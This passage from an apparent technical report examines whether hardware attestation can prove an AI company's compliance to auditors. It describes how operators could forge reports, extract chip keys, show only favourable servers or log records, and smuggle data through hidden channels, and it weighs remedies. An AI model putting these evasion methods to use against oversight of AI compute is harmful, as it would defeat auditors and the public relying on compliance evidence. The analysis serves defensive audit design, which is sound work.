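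Extracting a key that many chips share would do more damage than extracting one chip's own key. Suppose a provider has 10,000 machines of the same generation and firmware version, all sharing a key. An attacker who extracts it can impersonate any of them, and a verifier that rejects the key rejects every machine. With a chip's own key, the attacker could impersonate only one machine, and the verifier could reject that chip alone.

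A customer may still prefer the shared key because AMD issued it for Amazon's machines, so a genuine AMD server owned by someone else would fail the check. This doesn't help an auditor of Amazon, who already knows whose machines they are.

The report is also narrow. Eisoldt and colleagues found that its measurement covered only Amazon's firmware, which outsiders can rebuild and check against the measurement. Amazon's closed-source tool modifies the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer can't download the result. Amazon could therefore change the operating system without falsifying the report.

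### Why providers keep these roles

Eisoldt and colleagues studied five services and found that none let a customer rely on the chip maker alone. They suggest this is partly because many customers lack the skills or resources to supply their own firmware. They add that laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which can force providers to hand over data, may also influence the providers' designs. And some customers don't mind trusting the provider. When several drug companies pool their research data, for example, they mostly want protection from one another and regard the cloud as neutral.

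Other customers do need to exclude the provider. Gematik, which sets technical requirements for Germany's digital health services, requires that infrastructure companies be technically unable to build profiles of users or access the cryptographic keys.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on the transparency of Google's firmware until 2025, has defended a more modest aim for confidential computing, which is to make it too expensive for anyone to compel a provider to disclose customers' data. In remarks that *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes, Glaze calls it a mistake to design for a host that nobody trusts. Glaze argues that a provider wouldn't order its staff to steal the data, because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business."

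That argument is reasonable when a provider would gain little from reading its customer's data. It is weaker in an audit, where the provider may gain a lot from a false report and needs fewer people to produce one.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built Private Cloud Compute for AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device. Apple designs the server chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the service. The user's device checks the report and sends the request only if the server's software appears in a public log. Apple publishes the software images for researchers to inspect, and an outside observer monitors Apple's checks on the hardware.

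If the servers' reports are accurate, these measures prevent Apple from giving one user different software without entering it in the log, where researchers may notice it. A rogue employee would have to get past the same checks.

But Apple could also certify a key that it kept outside any server and use that key to sign a report with a measurement from the log. The user's device would accept the report, even though it wouldn't show that any server was running the published image. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach say that Apple alone controls manufacturing, provisioning and the integrity of the running system, and conclude that this arrangement doesn't allow independent third-party verification.

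The observer is the only one of Apple's safeguards that could address this problem directly. To do so, the observer would have to watch the inspections and also confirm that every certificate belonged to an inspected server. An auditor would also want to know who pays the observer and whether the observer can publish an objection.

### AI features in private messaging

Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), criticise the use of such services in messaging apps in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. They explain that end-to-end encryption helps give users a mathematical guarantee that the company behind the app can't read their messages. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone. But some features need a company's server, and they question technology companies'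 claim that putting a TEE on that server solves the problem.

The distinction in this section supports the EFF's concern. With end-to-end encryption, the company never receives the key to the messages, whereas with a TEE it receives the messages on its own premises, in a machine that is supposed to stop it from reading them. A user who wants privacy from the messaging company is in much the same position as an auditor, because the party they distrust runs the machines.

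Meta's system for WhatsApp uses AMD's chips, so Meta would need AMD's help or an extracted key to forge a report, whereas Apple would need neither. Users of both services still have to trust the software and the physical security of the data center.

### Software keys for audit logs

Many records of AI systems' decisions involve no special hardware. The AI company generates a signing key on an ordinary server and signs each record as its software writes it. There is no manufacturer's certificate or reference value, and the company can sign anything.

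To limit what people infer from such records, Abak proposes a format that separates a decision, the instruction that follows it, the resulting action, and the observed effect, because evidence of one isn't evidence of the next. For example, a record that the system decided to block an answer doesn't show that the system actually blocked it.

The format also has three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the hashes in a chain of records are consistent, but anyone could have made up the whole chain. The middle level adds a signature from a key that the verifier has accepted as the company's. At the highest, an independent witness also signs the latest entry and the number of records, so the company can't later remove entries from the end without detection.

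The company can still leave out a record before the witness sees it. Suppose an AI system answers ten requests, two of them with the filter off. If the company logs only the other eight, the witness signs a chain of eight valid records with no gaps in the sequence. Each record must include a statement of what it doesn't cover, but the company writes that statement too.

The signatures can still reveal tampering by people who don't have the key. If a hacker or an employee trying to hide a mistake alters the stored log, the signatures will no longer match it. If a contractor keeps the log for the AI company, the company can check that the contractor hasn't changed it.

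### Control without the key

An operator can also mislead an auditor even when the chip signs only true reports. In the toy example, a machine reports 83 with the filter on and 3 with it off. An operator who runs the verifier can receive a genuine report of 3 and return "pass". An operator who supplies the reference values can add 3 to the approved list, and the auditor will catch this only by finding out what 3 stands for.

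The AI company Cohere has given up some of this control. Its *Remote Attestation* describes how customers check its encrypted model service. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side sends a nonce and checks the raw evidence that comes back, while NVIDIA's service checks the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority issues the verdict. Cohere still publishes the expected measurements itself, but it signs every release and records it in a public log, and it says outsiders can rebuild the software from open source.

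If the builds reproduce, Cohere can't pass off unseen software as the approved version. An auditor would still need to examine the checking program, which comes from Cohere, and find out who wrote the virtual TPM that supplies some of the measurements on AMD machines. The auditor should give no weight to the verification badge in Cohere's app, because Cohere controls the app.

Intel offers proof that its own verifier was running unmodified code. Cohere says this protects customers even if someone at the verification service is dishonest. The proof consists of quotes from Intel's SGX enclaves, so customers can rely less on Intel's staff but must still trust Intel itself.

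Even with an honest verifier and sound reference values, an operator can choose which reports the auditor sees. Under the passport model, it can collect verdicts on all of its machines and hand over only the good ones. Suppose it has turned off the filter on 125 of its 1,250 servers, and the auditor wants to test 20:

- If the operator picks the 20, it will pick servers with the filter on and pass every time.
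- If the auditor picks them at random, the operator has about a 12% chance that none of the 125 is among them.
- If the auditor also excuses up to two servers that don't answer, the operator can keep those two silent and blame a breakdown. Its chance of passing rises to about 68%.

The auditor should therefore choose the servers and the times, record every challenge, and treat a missing response as a failure until someone independent has examined the server. The list of servers must also come from a source other than the operator, or it may omit the 125.

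### Who could produce a false report

The table assumes that nobody has extracted a key from a chip. "False report" includes a false verdict or log entry.

| Scheme | Who could produce a false report unaided | Whose conduct it gives independent evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Software-signed audit log | Whoever holds the signing key, usually the AI company | People without the key who might alter the log |
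| Any chip, with an operator-run verifier | The operator | Nobody the operator wants to protect, unless the auditor also checks the raw reports |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | AI companies that rent from Amazon |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Individual employees and outside attackers, but not Apple |
| Azure confidential virtual machines | Microsoft, about the operating system; AMD or Intel, about everything | AI companies that rent from Microsoft |
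| Google Cloud with Intel TDX | Google, about the kernel and later stages; Intel, about everything | AI companies that rent from Google, if the auditor can confirm that the machine is Google's |
| AWS with SEV-SNP and a provider key | AMD | Amazon, but only about the firmware |
| Cohere's service on AMD machines | AMD or NVIDIA, about its own chip; the virtual TPM's author, about the measurements it records | Cohere, if someone independent rebuilds the software and examines the checking program |

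## When the operator has custody of the machine that holds the key

An AI company that runs Intel or AMD servers in its own data centre can't certify a fake processor, because only the manufacturer can issue the certificates, but it does have the real processors. If it can extract a key from one of them, or make one sign a false measurement, it can produce a false report that verifies against the manufacturer's certificate. Intel and AMD only promise to prevent this when the attacker uses software.

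### What the manufacturers promise

Both companies treat the host's software, including the hypervisor, as hostile, but neither promises to protect a server against an owner who opens the case. In September 2025, researchers reported that someone with access to the motherboard could compromise virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no fix because the attack was outside its published threat model, the list of attackers that a design is meant to resist. A month later, it said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

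Intel (2025) writes that the memory encryption on its servers offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. The company points out that it said this in 2021, and it declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Asad and colleagues think the recent physical attacks support AMD's decision to exclude such attacks from its threat model. That is a fair description of what AMD sells. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. An auditor wants TEEs for the same reason. Intel advises anyone relying on a report to understand how the machine behind it is physically protected, but when the machine is in the operator's own building, the operator provides that protection.

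### Why large servers gave up freshness

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, so the data travels over wires that the owner can reach. Encryption hides the data, but protecting it from tampering would also require integrity, which lets the processor detect altered values, and freshness, which lets it detect old values that someone has put back.

Suppose a toy processor stores the value v at address a as (v + 31a + 10) mod 97, where 10 is the secret key. At address 2, "filter off" (0) becomes 72 and "filter on" (1) becomes 73. The program first stores a 0 and later replaces it with a 1. Someone who then makes the memory return the old 72 can turn the filter off without knowing the key, because the processor decrypts 72 to 0. An observer can also tell when a value recurs, because the same value at the same address always gives the same number. Real encryption is far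 stronger than this sum, but on current servers it also gives the same output for the same value at the same address.

Intel's earlier design for PCs gave each block of memory a version number that changed with every write. Suppose the processor in the toy example also adds 17 times the version number. The first write, a 0 at version 1, becomes 72 + 17 = 89. The second, a 1 at version 2, becomes 73 + 34 = 107, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 97. If someone then restores the 89, the processor subtracts 72 and 34 and gets -17, which is equivalent to 80 modulo 97 and is neither 0 nor 1. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) explains that real designs of this kind also keep a tree of checks over the version numbers, since an attacker could otherwise restore an old number along with the old data.

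Each 64-byte block in that scheme needs an 8-byte version number. The numbers take up 64 megabytes for 512 megabytes of memory, but 128 gigabytes for a terabyte, and the tree grows too. Intel dropped the scheme on servers to go from 512 megabytes of protected memory to a terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues. A large AI model wouldn't have fitted in the older design. *SecScale* (2024) describes the replacement as much faster and easier to scale, but without the freshness guarantee. Intel's own paper, *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, names aliasing as the largest remaining concern. In aliasing, two addresses lead to the same piece of memory, which lets someone replay old data.

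### The record so far

An operator can get a false report in two ways, both of which researchers have carried out. It can extract the key and sign whatever it likes on any computer, or it can leave the key in place and make the chip sign a false measurement.

Some attacks used a device attached to the server's memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that the device for Battering RAM cost under $50. Other attacks used only software, as in *RMPocalypse*, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *Mior* (2026).

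| Date and name | Product | Access assumed | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the older DDR4 memory | Physical | Contents of SGX enclaves, and false attestation on AMD | Out of scope. AMD planned no fix; Intel pointed to an integrity mode on newer chips |
| October 2025, RMPocalypse | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | False attestation values and access to protected memory | Firmware update |
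| October 2025, TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the host's software | An Intel certification key, and false Intel reports accepted at the highest trust status | Out of scope for both companies |
| April 2026, Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP, confirmed on Zen 5 chips | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | False reports and access to protected memory | Firmware updates |
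| May 2026, MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP chips (Milan) | Control of the host's software and stored firmware | The chip's fused secret, and so valid reports for any firmware version | AMD called the first step a legacy attack and saw no need to act on the second |
| September 2026, DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | One brief physical visit, plus control of the host's software | Valid Intel TDX reports containing a false measurement | The researchers told both companies in advance; both already excluded physical attacks |
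| November 2026, Mior | AMD SEV-SNP, tested on one Zen 5 chip | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Reports describing the wrong software, and access to protected memory | Firmware dated August, with more planned for December |

TEE.fail reported a physical attack using equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the figure at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought mostly second-hand parts and judged the work to be within a hobbyist's reach. They extracted Intel's Provisioning Certification Key from a machine that Intel's data marked "UpToDate". With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report, so a verifier could make all six checks correctly and still accept a false report. On AMD's machines, they extracted a program's signing keys rather than the chip's attestation key. That is still serious for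 an auditor, because someone who has a server's private key can relay another machine's report.

DDRop gets a false report without extracting any key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine on an Intel server, replaced its recorded measurement with that of approved software, and received a valid report. A dishonest operator under audit would want to do something close to this, because it would be lying about a virtual machine that it started itself. Most research on TEEs instead concerns a host who attacks a customer's virtual machine. Intel's optional integrity mode blocked some of the team's attacks on other people's virtual machines, but it did not prevent this attack. A list of approved chips wouldn't help either, since the false report comes from a chip on the list.

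None of the three attacks that corrupted the start-up of AMD's SEV-SNP required anyone to open a server. AMD says customers needn't trust the BIOS, so Fabricked and Mior broke a promise AMD had made. Fabricked worked every time. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes one test in which the Mior team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The malicious machine's reports then described the harmless one.

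### Flaws that an update repairs

AMD issued firmware fixes for the Fabricked attack, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* lists patches for three generations of chips. Once a fix is available, the auditor can require it by raising the minimum firmware version, even if the operator is dishonest.

A verifier has to check the right field of the report to learn whether the operator has installed a fix. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD describes fixes for a flaw that it considered outside its threat model but decided to mitigate. A bit in the report's platform information indicates the fix. One of the updates for Milan chips left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier that compared only bootloader versions couldn't tell whether the operator had installed that update.

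Repairs also take time. Researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance in April 2026. For some or all of those eight months, an operator who had found the same flaw could have produced false reports from a machine with the latest firmware. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior appeared within about 13 months, and all three corrupted the table that records who owns each page of memory. The Mior team says its flaw is separate from Fabricked and from the fix for it. Auditors would be unwise to assume that nobody will find a fourth. They should keep old reports, which record the firmware version, so that they can discount any that turn out to come from a vulnerable version.

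### Flaws that last as long as the hardware

AMD and the researchers disagree about the May 2026 result. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes it as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin accept that the 2021 update limits the first step to obtaining the keys for the oldest firmware. But the first code the chip runs is permanent, so the owner can always reinstall the old firmware and go on to the second step, which extracts the fused secret.

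Since that secret yields the keys for every version, updating a Milan chip's firmware doesn't make its reports trustworthy again. The keys that AMD issues to cloud providers may also be exposed on these chips, because the chip's own key protects them while the provider loads them. The auditor's remedy is to refuse reports from the whole generation. Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks the first step of the attack.

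The auditor can't avoid the memory flaws by asking for newer chips. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it couldn't change the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, and they say their results affect nearly every server TEE on sale. DDRop then showed that an attacker could tamper with current memory as well as observe it. AMD has reduced the exposure a little by adding a start-up check for duplicate addresses, and the attestation report includes the result, but Battering RAM creates its duplicates after the check has finished.

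A lasting fix requires new processors. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes a design that detects replayed data. In the paper's experiments, it ran about 10% slower than the encryption servers use now. This suggests large machines can check that data is current without a large slowdown, although the design is still research and far from being a product.

### An intruder and an owner

A manufacturer can reasonably leave physical attacks out of its threat model if the attacker is a stranger who has to get into a guarded building, find the right server, fit a device and leave before anyone notices. DDRop's device is small and runs at full speed, whereas earlier devices for DDR5 memory were bulky and slowed the machine down. After one visit to fit it, the attacker can do the rest remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a rogue technician, someone who handles the server during delivery,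 or an official with legal power to demand access could fit it.

An intruder risks discovery with each attempt to extract the key, but the machine's owner doesn't. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of working and, for an intruder, a separate 20% chance of being detected. The intruder then has a 0.08 chance of succeeding unnoticed on any one attempt and a 0.72 chance of failing unnoticed and being able to try again. An intruder who keeps trying therefore has a 0.08 / (1 − 0.72), or 29%, chance of succeeding without being caught. An owner who makes 50 attempts in a locked room has a 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, chance of succeeding. The owner can also practise on spare servers and break a few.

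An operator could easily afford this attack. The parts for one DDRop device cost $159 when the team built ten, not counting labour, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team is publishing the designs and code. An operator would need under $20,000 of parts to lie about 125 servers, and less if one extracted key could sign reports for all of them.

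This affects how much a report should raise the auditor's confidence in the operator's compliance. A 1% chance that a non-compliant operator could obtain a valid report may be about right for a company that rents its machines and can't touch them. For a company with its own data centre and hardware engineers, the auditor might think 50% more realistic. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and a valid report raises the probability of compliance from 0.8 to only 0.89. If the auditor puts the chance at 90%, the probability rises to only 0.82.

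### Replies on the manufacturers' side

All of these results come from laboratories. In an October 2025 article reposted by RedGem (2025), The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. That should reassure a customer somewhat, because victims of data or money theft often notice it. It is much weaker evidence for an auditor. A false report passes the checks, the operator has no reason to complain about it, and no victim sees anything missing, so one would expect no known cases whether or not operators were producing false reports.

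Guards, cameras and staff make an attack harder, and they can protect against the company under audit if they answer to someone else. An AI company that rents from an independent cloud provider would have to get past the provider's guards or persuade the provider to help. When the company owns the building, its guards keep outsiders out but don't stop the company itself. Employees might still report the tampering, but fitting a device or installing altered firmware could take as few as two people. Outside inspections help only if the owner can't choose when they happen or what the inspectors examine.

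The last reply is that most buyers of confidential computing need protection only from software attacks by other tenants, hackers who have broken into the host, or an administrator working remotely. Physical attacks matter little to these buyers, and software flaws matter only until an update fixes them. This is a good defence of the product, but it doesn't apply to an auditor checking the operator itself, which controls the server and its BIOS and can physically tamper with the hardware. The reports can still help the auditor by revealing a change that a hacker or a remote employee makes without the company's knowledge.

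## Ways to make the evidence independent of the operator

An operator who can use or extract the attestation key can get a valid report no matter what its machines are running. This is premise 2 of the circularity argument, and most proposed remedies address it. Some add another party's signature, and others take the machines out of the operator's sole control. A few replace the report with evidence that would still be reliable if every attestation key had leaked.

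### A second signature

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify its format, and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe how a cloud provider would use it:

1. The provider records the permanent number of each processor it buys.
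2. When a server first starts, it generates another identifier, the Platform Instance Identity, say a7c1. Intel signs a manifest linking a7c1 to the processors inside.
3. The provider checks those processors against its records. It then signs an endorsement stating that a7c1 belongs to, for example, csp.example, with a start and an end date.
4. The server's quotes carry the identifier a7c1.
5. The verifier finds the endorsement for a7c1, checks its signature and dates, and gives the auditor the owner's name. It should also name whoever signed.

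Someone running Google's published firmware at home would have no such endorsement to present with the quote. Intel has begun releasing the necessary software. Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, and in July 2026 Bronk and colleagues listed open-source tools for signing and checking endorsements. Earlier that year, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compared the options and reported no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

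An endorsement identifies the server but gives no information about the hypervisor running on it. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a protocol that Rezabek and colleagues designed, covers both. It uses a physical Trusted Platform Module in the server, whose key the data centre's owner has certified. For a rented server with untrusted host software, it works like this:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature records measurements of the hypervisor and of a virtual Trusted Platform Module in the physical module's registers.
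2. The virtual module creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical module signs a hash of the matching public key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts the same hash in its attestation report.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and gets two signed statements, one that chains back to Intel and one that chains back to the data centre's owner. It checks that the nonces, the hash and the overlapping measurements agree.

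Two servers with the same software produce the same measurements, so the measurements alone wouldn't identify the server. The owner's certificate identifies the physical module, and the hash ties the virtual machine to it. The approved host software must also answer requests only from virtual machines on its own server. Otherwise a machine elsewhere could get the module's signature over the network.

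Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's chips lack the registers that the comparison needs for later stages of start-up. The protocol also has a weaker version for services in which the cloud provider runs both the hypervisor and the virtual module. In that version, the link between the two statements depends on the provider's honesty.

For machines whose data-centre owners won't sign anything, an alliance that also calls itself Proof of Cloud is building a list of inspected processors. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. The alliance plans to add DCEA and then continuous monitoring, but neither was running in the first half of 2026, and outsiders couldn't yet search the list. Inspecting processors one by one is also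 slow.

All these schemes target premise 2 by giving the auditor a reason to believe the operator can't physically reach the machine. The auditor still trusts the chip's manufacturer and now also trusts whoever signed the statement about the machine.

### When the data-centre owner is under audit

All this works only if the data centre's owner is honest. An AI company that owns its data centre can endorse any server it likes and open any server it has endorsed. The value of the signature therefore depends on who made it:

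| Who signs the endorsement | If the AI company rents the server | If the AI company owns the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre's owner | Another company vouches for the server | The company under audit vouches for itself |
| A contractor paid by the owner | Much the same | Little better, unless the contractor can refuse without losing business |
| An inspector appointed by the auditor | Evidence independent of both companies | Evidence independent of the AI company, as of the last visit |

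Intel's format already allows an outside signer. Bronk and colleagues separate the signer from the owner so that a cloud provider or a provisioning service can sign on an owner's behalf, and an inspector could use the same arrangement. They let the relying party decide which signers to accept. Most customers will probably want the signer and the owner to match, or at least have a known relationship. An auditor should instead reject any endorsement that the operator signed for itself.

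DCEA could change in the same way. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for servers on a company's own premises by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors.

An inspector's signature can remain valid after the facts it describes have changed. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building without resetting it, and the machine would keep its identifier and continue to pass attestation. A reset gives the machine a new identifier that the old endorsement doesn't match, but while an honest owner resets a server before selling it, a dishonest one would skip that step.

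The endorsement then remains usable until it expires, and Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods because the format has no way to withdraw a single endorsement. An inspector who found server 17 missing could revoke the certificate behind a whole batch of endorsements, but would then have to reissue the others. With 30-day endorsements, a missing server would stop passing within a month, but in a data centre with 1,250 servers, the inspector would have to check about 57 servers every working day.

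A reset doesn't fully deal with stolen keys either. Someone who extracted the server's key before the reset could presumably keep signing quotes with the old identifier, and the old endorsement would match those quotes. To reject them, a verifier would have to know which endorsements were current, or wait for Intel to revoke the key's certificate.

### Shared custody

Inspections also don't show what happens to the server between visits, which the auditor needs to know. The device in the DDRop attack takes minutes to install, so an operator could install one the day after the inspector leaves.

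A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether anyone has opened it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules should aim for this kind of evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. But a seal gives weak protection if the operator can study it for months in its own building, because the operator can practise on copies.

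Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, therefore relies on people as well as seals. It considers the hardest case, an agreement between rival states in which each government may conspire with all of its companies. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that, left unguarded, reliably reveals tampering by such a capable owner. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the building's perimeter and the cabling of the monitoring equipment. Inspectors would examine other components at random, working in teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

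Joint guarding puts the owner in much the same position as an intruder, who risks detection at each attempt to extract a key. In the earlier example, an owner working in a locked room was almost certain to succeed, while an intruder had only a 29% chance of succeeding unnoticed. If the auditor starts with a 0.8 probability that the owner is complying and no alarm has sounded, a valid report leaves that probability at 0.80 when the owner is unguarded and raises it to 0.93 when the owner is guarded. If the guards would notice half of all attempts, the owner's chance of success falls to 9% and the auditor's probability rises to 0.98.

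The auditor now has to trust the guards, the cameras and the people who check the seals. The operator has to trust them too, because they work close to its weights and its customers' data. An AI company may refuse guards that a rival or a foreign government has chosen, so the auditor and the operator would have to agree on the guards.

### A verifier and key service that the operator doesn't run

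A third party can take over the parts of attestation that don't involve the chip. It would choose which servers to check and when, send the nonces, hold the reference values, and record every failure. The operator could then no longer pass off a bad report as a good one or hand over only its good results.

The same party could also control a key that the operator needs. For example, it could issue each approved server a certificate that lasts a day, and customers' apps could refuse to connect to a server without one. An operator that ran unapproved software on a machine would then lose customer traffic there. This covers requests from apps that enforce the rule, but not training or internal use. Withholding the key to a model's weights would not constrain the company that trained it, because the company already has a copy of the weights.

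Neither arrangement addresses premise 2, because an operator that can forge a report can send the forgery to an honest verifier, which will pass it and release the key. A third-party verifier is useful mainly alongside a second signature or shared custody. The auditor has to trust the verifier to be honest, and the operator has to trust it to stay online, since an outage could shut down the service.

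### The same audit on several makers' hardware

An auditor worried about one manufacturer could run the same test of a model on TEEs from three manufacturers. Suppose each TEE has an independent 10% chance of being broken. If the auditor accepts a score only when all three agree, a false score requires all three to be broken, which has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, chance. But each TEE needs a copy of the weights, and the weights leak if any one is broken, which has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27%, chance.

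*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that if several operators run the same workload, one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy in the results, but that each operator holding a secret is another place where it can leak. The same reasoning applies to chip makers. Splitting the data so that no machine holds all of it would restore secrecy, but it would also slow computation and greatly increase network traffic.

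The 0.1% figure is also too low if the failures aren't independent. TEE.fail and DDRop worked on both Intel's and AMD's memory, and an operator that held all three machines could attack each in turn. The machines should therefore have different hosts as well as different makers. Premise 2 would then apply only to an operator that could reach several separate keys, and the auditor would have to trust only that at least one maker and its host were sound.

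### Open designs and keys from physical variation

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a chip's root of trust. Ansari reports that researchers have recommended them for a "guarantee processor", which would sit with an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor its instructions and data. Both designs exist, but the guarantee processor would perform on-chip metering, which Ansari says still needs research and development, noting that there are no working prototypes.

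Anyone can look for flaws in an open design, so the auditor depends less on the designer. But the auditor still has to know that the chip in server 17 matches the design, and so depends on the factory as much as before. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved problem. Researchers have also sabotaged a chip by altering the distribution of dopants, the impurities that determine how its transistors behave. Cankaya notes that this change adds no components and leaves the layout the same, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

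A physically unclonable function (PUF) addresses premise 2 more directly, by making the key hard to extract. Suppose a chip contains eight pairs of wires, and the two wires in each pair are meant to be identical. Tiny manufacturing differences make one of them slightly faster. The chip records 1 for each pair where the left wire is faster and 0 where the right wire is, and uses the resulting string, say 10110010, as its key. Another chip of the same design would probably get a different string. The chip measures the wires again whenever it needs the key, so it doesn't have to store it, and probing the chip tends to destroy the differences. A real PUF uses far more pairs and corrects measurement errors.

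With a suitable PUF design, the manufacturer needn't have a copy of the key either, whereas AMD can probably calculate the keys of its current chips. Somebody would still have to certify that the public key belonged to a real chip. A PUF also wouldn't stop an attack like DDRop, which doesn't extract the key.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a four-year programme to build a signing device around a PUF, along with work on open chips that outsiders can inspect without destroying them. A complete TEE of this kind still needs a feasibility study before anyone can start building it.

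### Recomputing a sample of the work

If the auditor can repeat some of the operator's work and get the same answers, premise 2 no longer matters, because the evidence doesn't rest on an attestation key. Cankaya proposes to do this inside the operator's data centre without letting any confidential data out:

1. A network tap copies all traffic in and out of a group of AI servers and hashes it. Only the hashes leave the building, and both the operator and the auditor receive them.
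2. The operator keeps the original traffic and a record of which hashes belong to which request.
3. The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated room in its data centre.
4. The room contains at least three small computing clusters from separate supply chains. The operator trusts one, the auditor trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each checks the data against the hash, repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded answer.
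5. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

The operator can't change its records after the tap has hashed them, and doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will pick. If the operator served a cheaper model than it declared, the recomputed answers won't match the recorded ones. Missing data counts as a failure. Disagreement between the clusters blocks the verdict and starts an investigation.

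The operator recomputes the tap's hashes to check that the auditor's device is sending out nothing else. Simple glass splitters give both sides a copy of the same signal. The splitters are among the few parts that both sides have to inspect, and they contain no electronics that could hide a back door.

Recomputation must round numbers the same way as the original run, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chips added them. Cankaya proposes recording the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Another kind of computer can then add the numbers in the same order. Only the last of these items changes from moment to moment, so keeping the record adds little overhead. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with about 4 billion parameters, using software that hasn't yet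 been optimised for speed.

The auditor's cluster may need GPUs that the auditor doesn't trust. A small trusted computer can give such a GPU the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed answer. A compromised GPU then can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation.

Only a small share of the work needs checking. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

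| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 1% of records are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the operator has a million records or a billion. This assumes that a check on a false record always finds the fault. The calculation covers only work that passed through a tap, so the evidence is still incomplete if some servers have no taps.

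Traffic might also bypass the tap, for instance as radio signals or fluctuations on a power line. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such hidden channels below about a kilobit per second, but not to eliminate them. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry 125 characters of plain text per second, enough to give a few people secret access to a model.

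The auditor has to trust its own cluster, the guards who protect the taps, and whoever checked that no other cable leaves the servers. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built it yet. Cankaya explicitly asks for criticism and lists the unfinished parts, which include a tamper-resistant filter for hidden messages in network traffic. Training is also harder to monitor than a service that answers requests, because far more data moves between the chips.

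### Measuring power and memory

Power meters provide evidence about computation that the operator hasn't declared. If each GPU and its share of the building's equipment draws one kilowatt, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs draws 10 megawatts, and hidden work on 1% of the GPUs draws 100 kilowatts. A meter can easily register 100 kilowatts, but to detect the hidden work, the auditor also has to predict the power used by the declared work to within 1%. Baker and colleagues list that prediction as an open problem.

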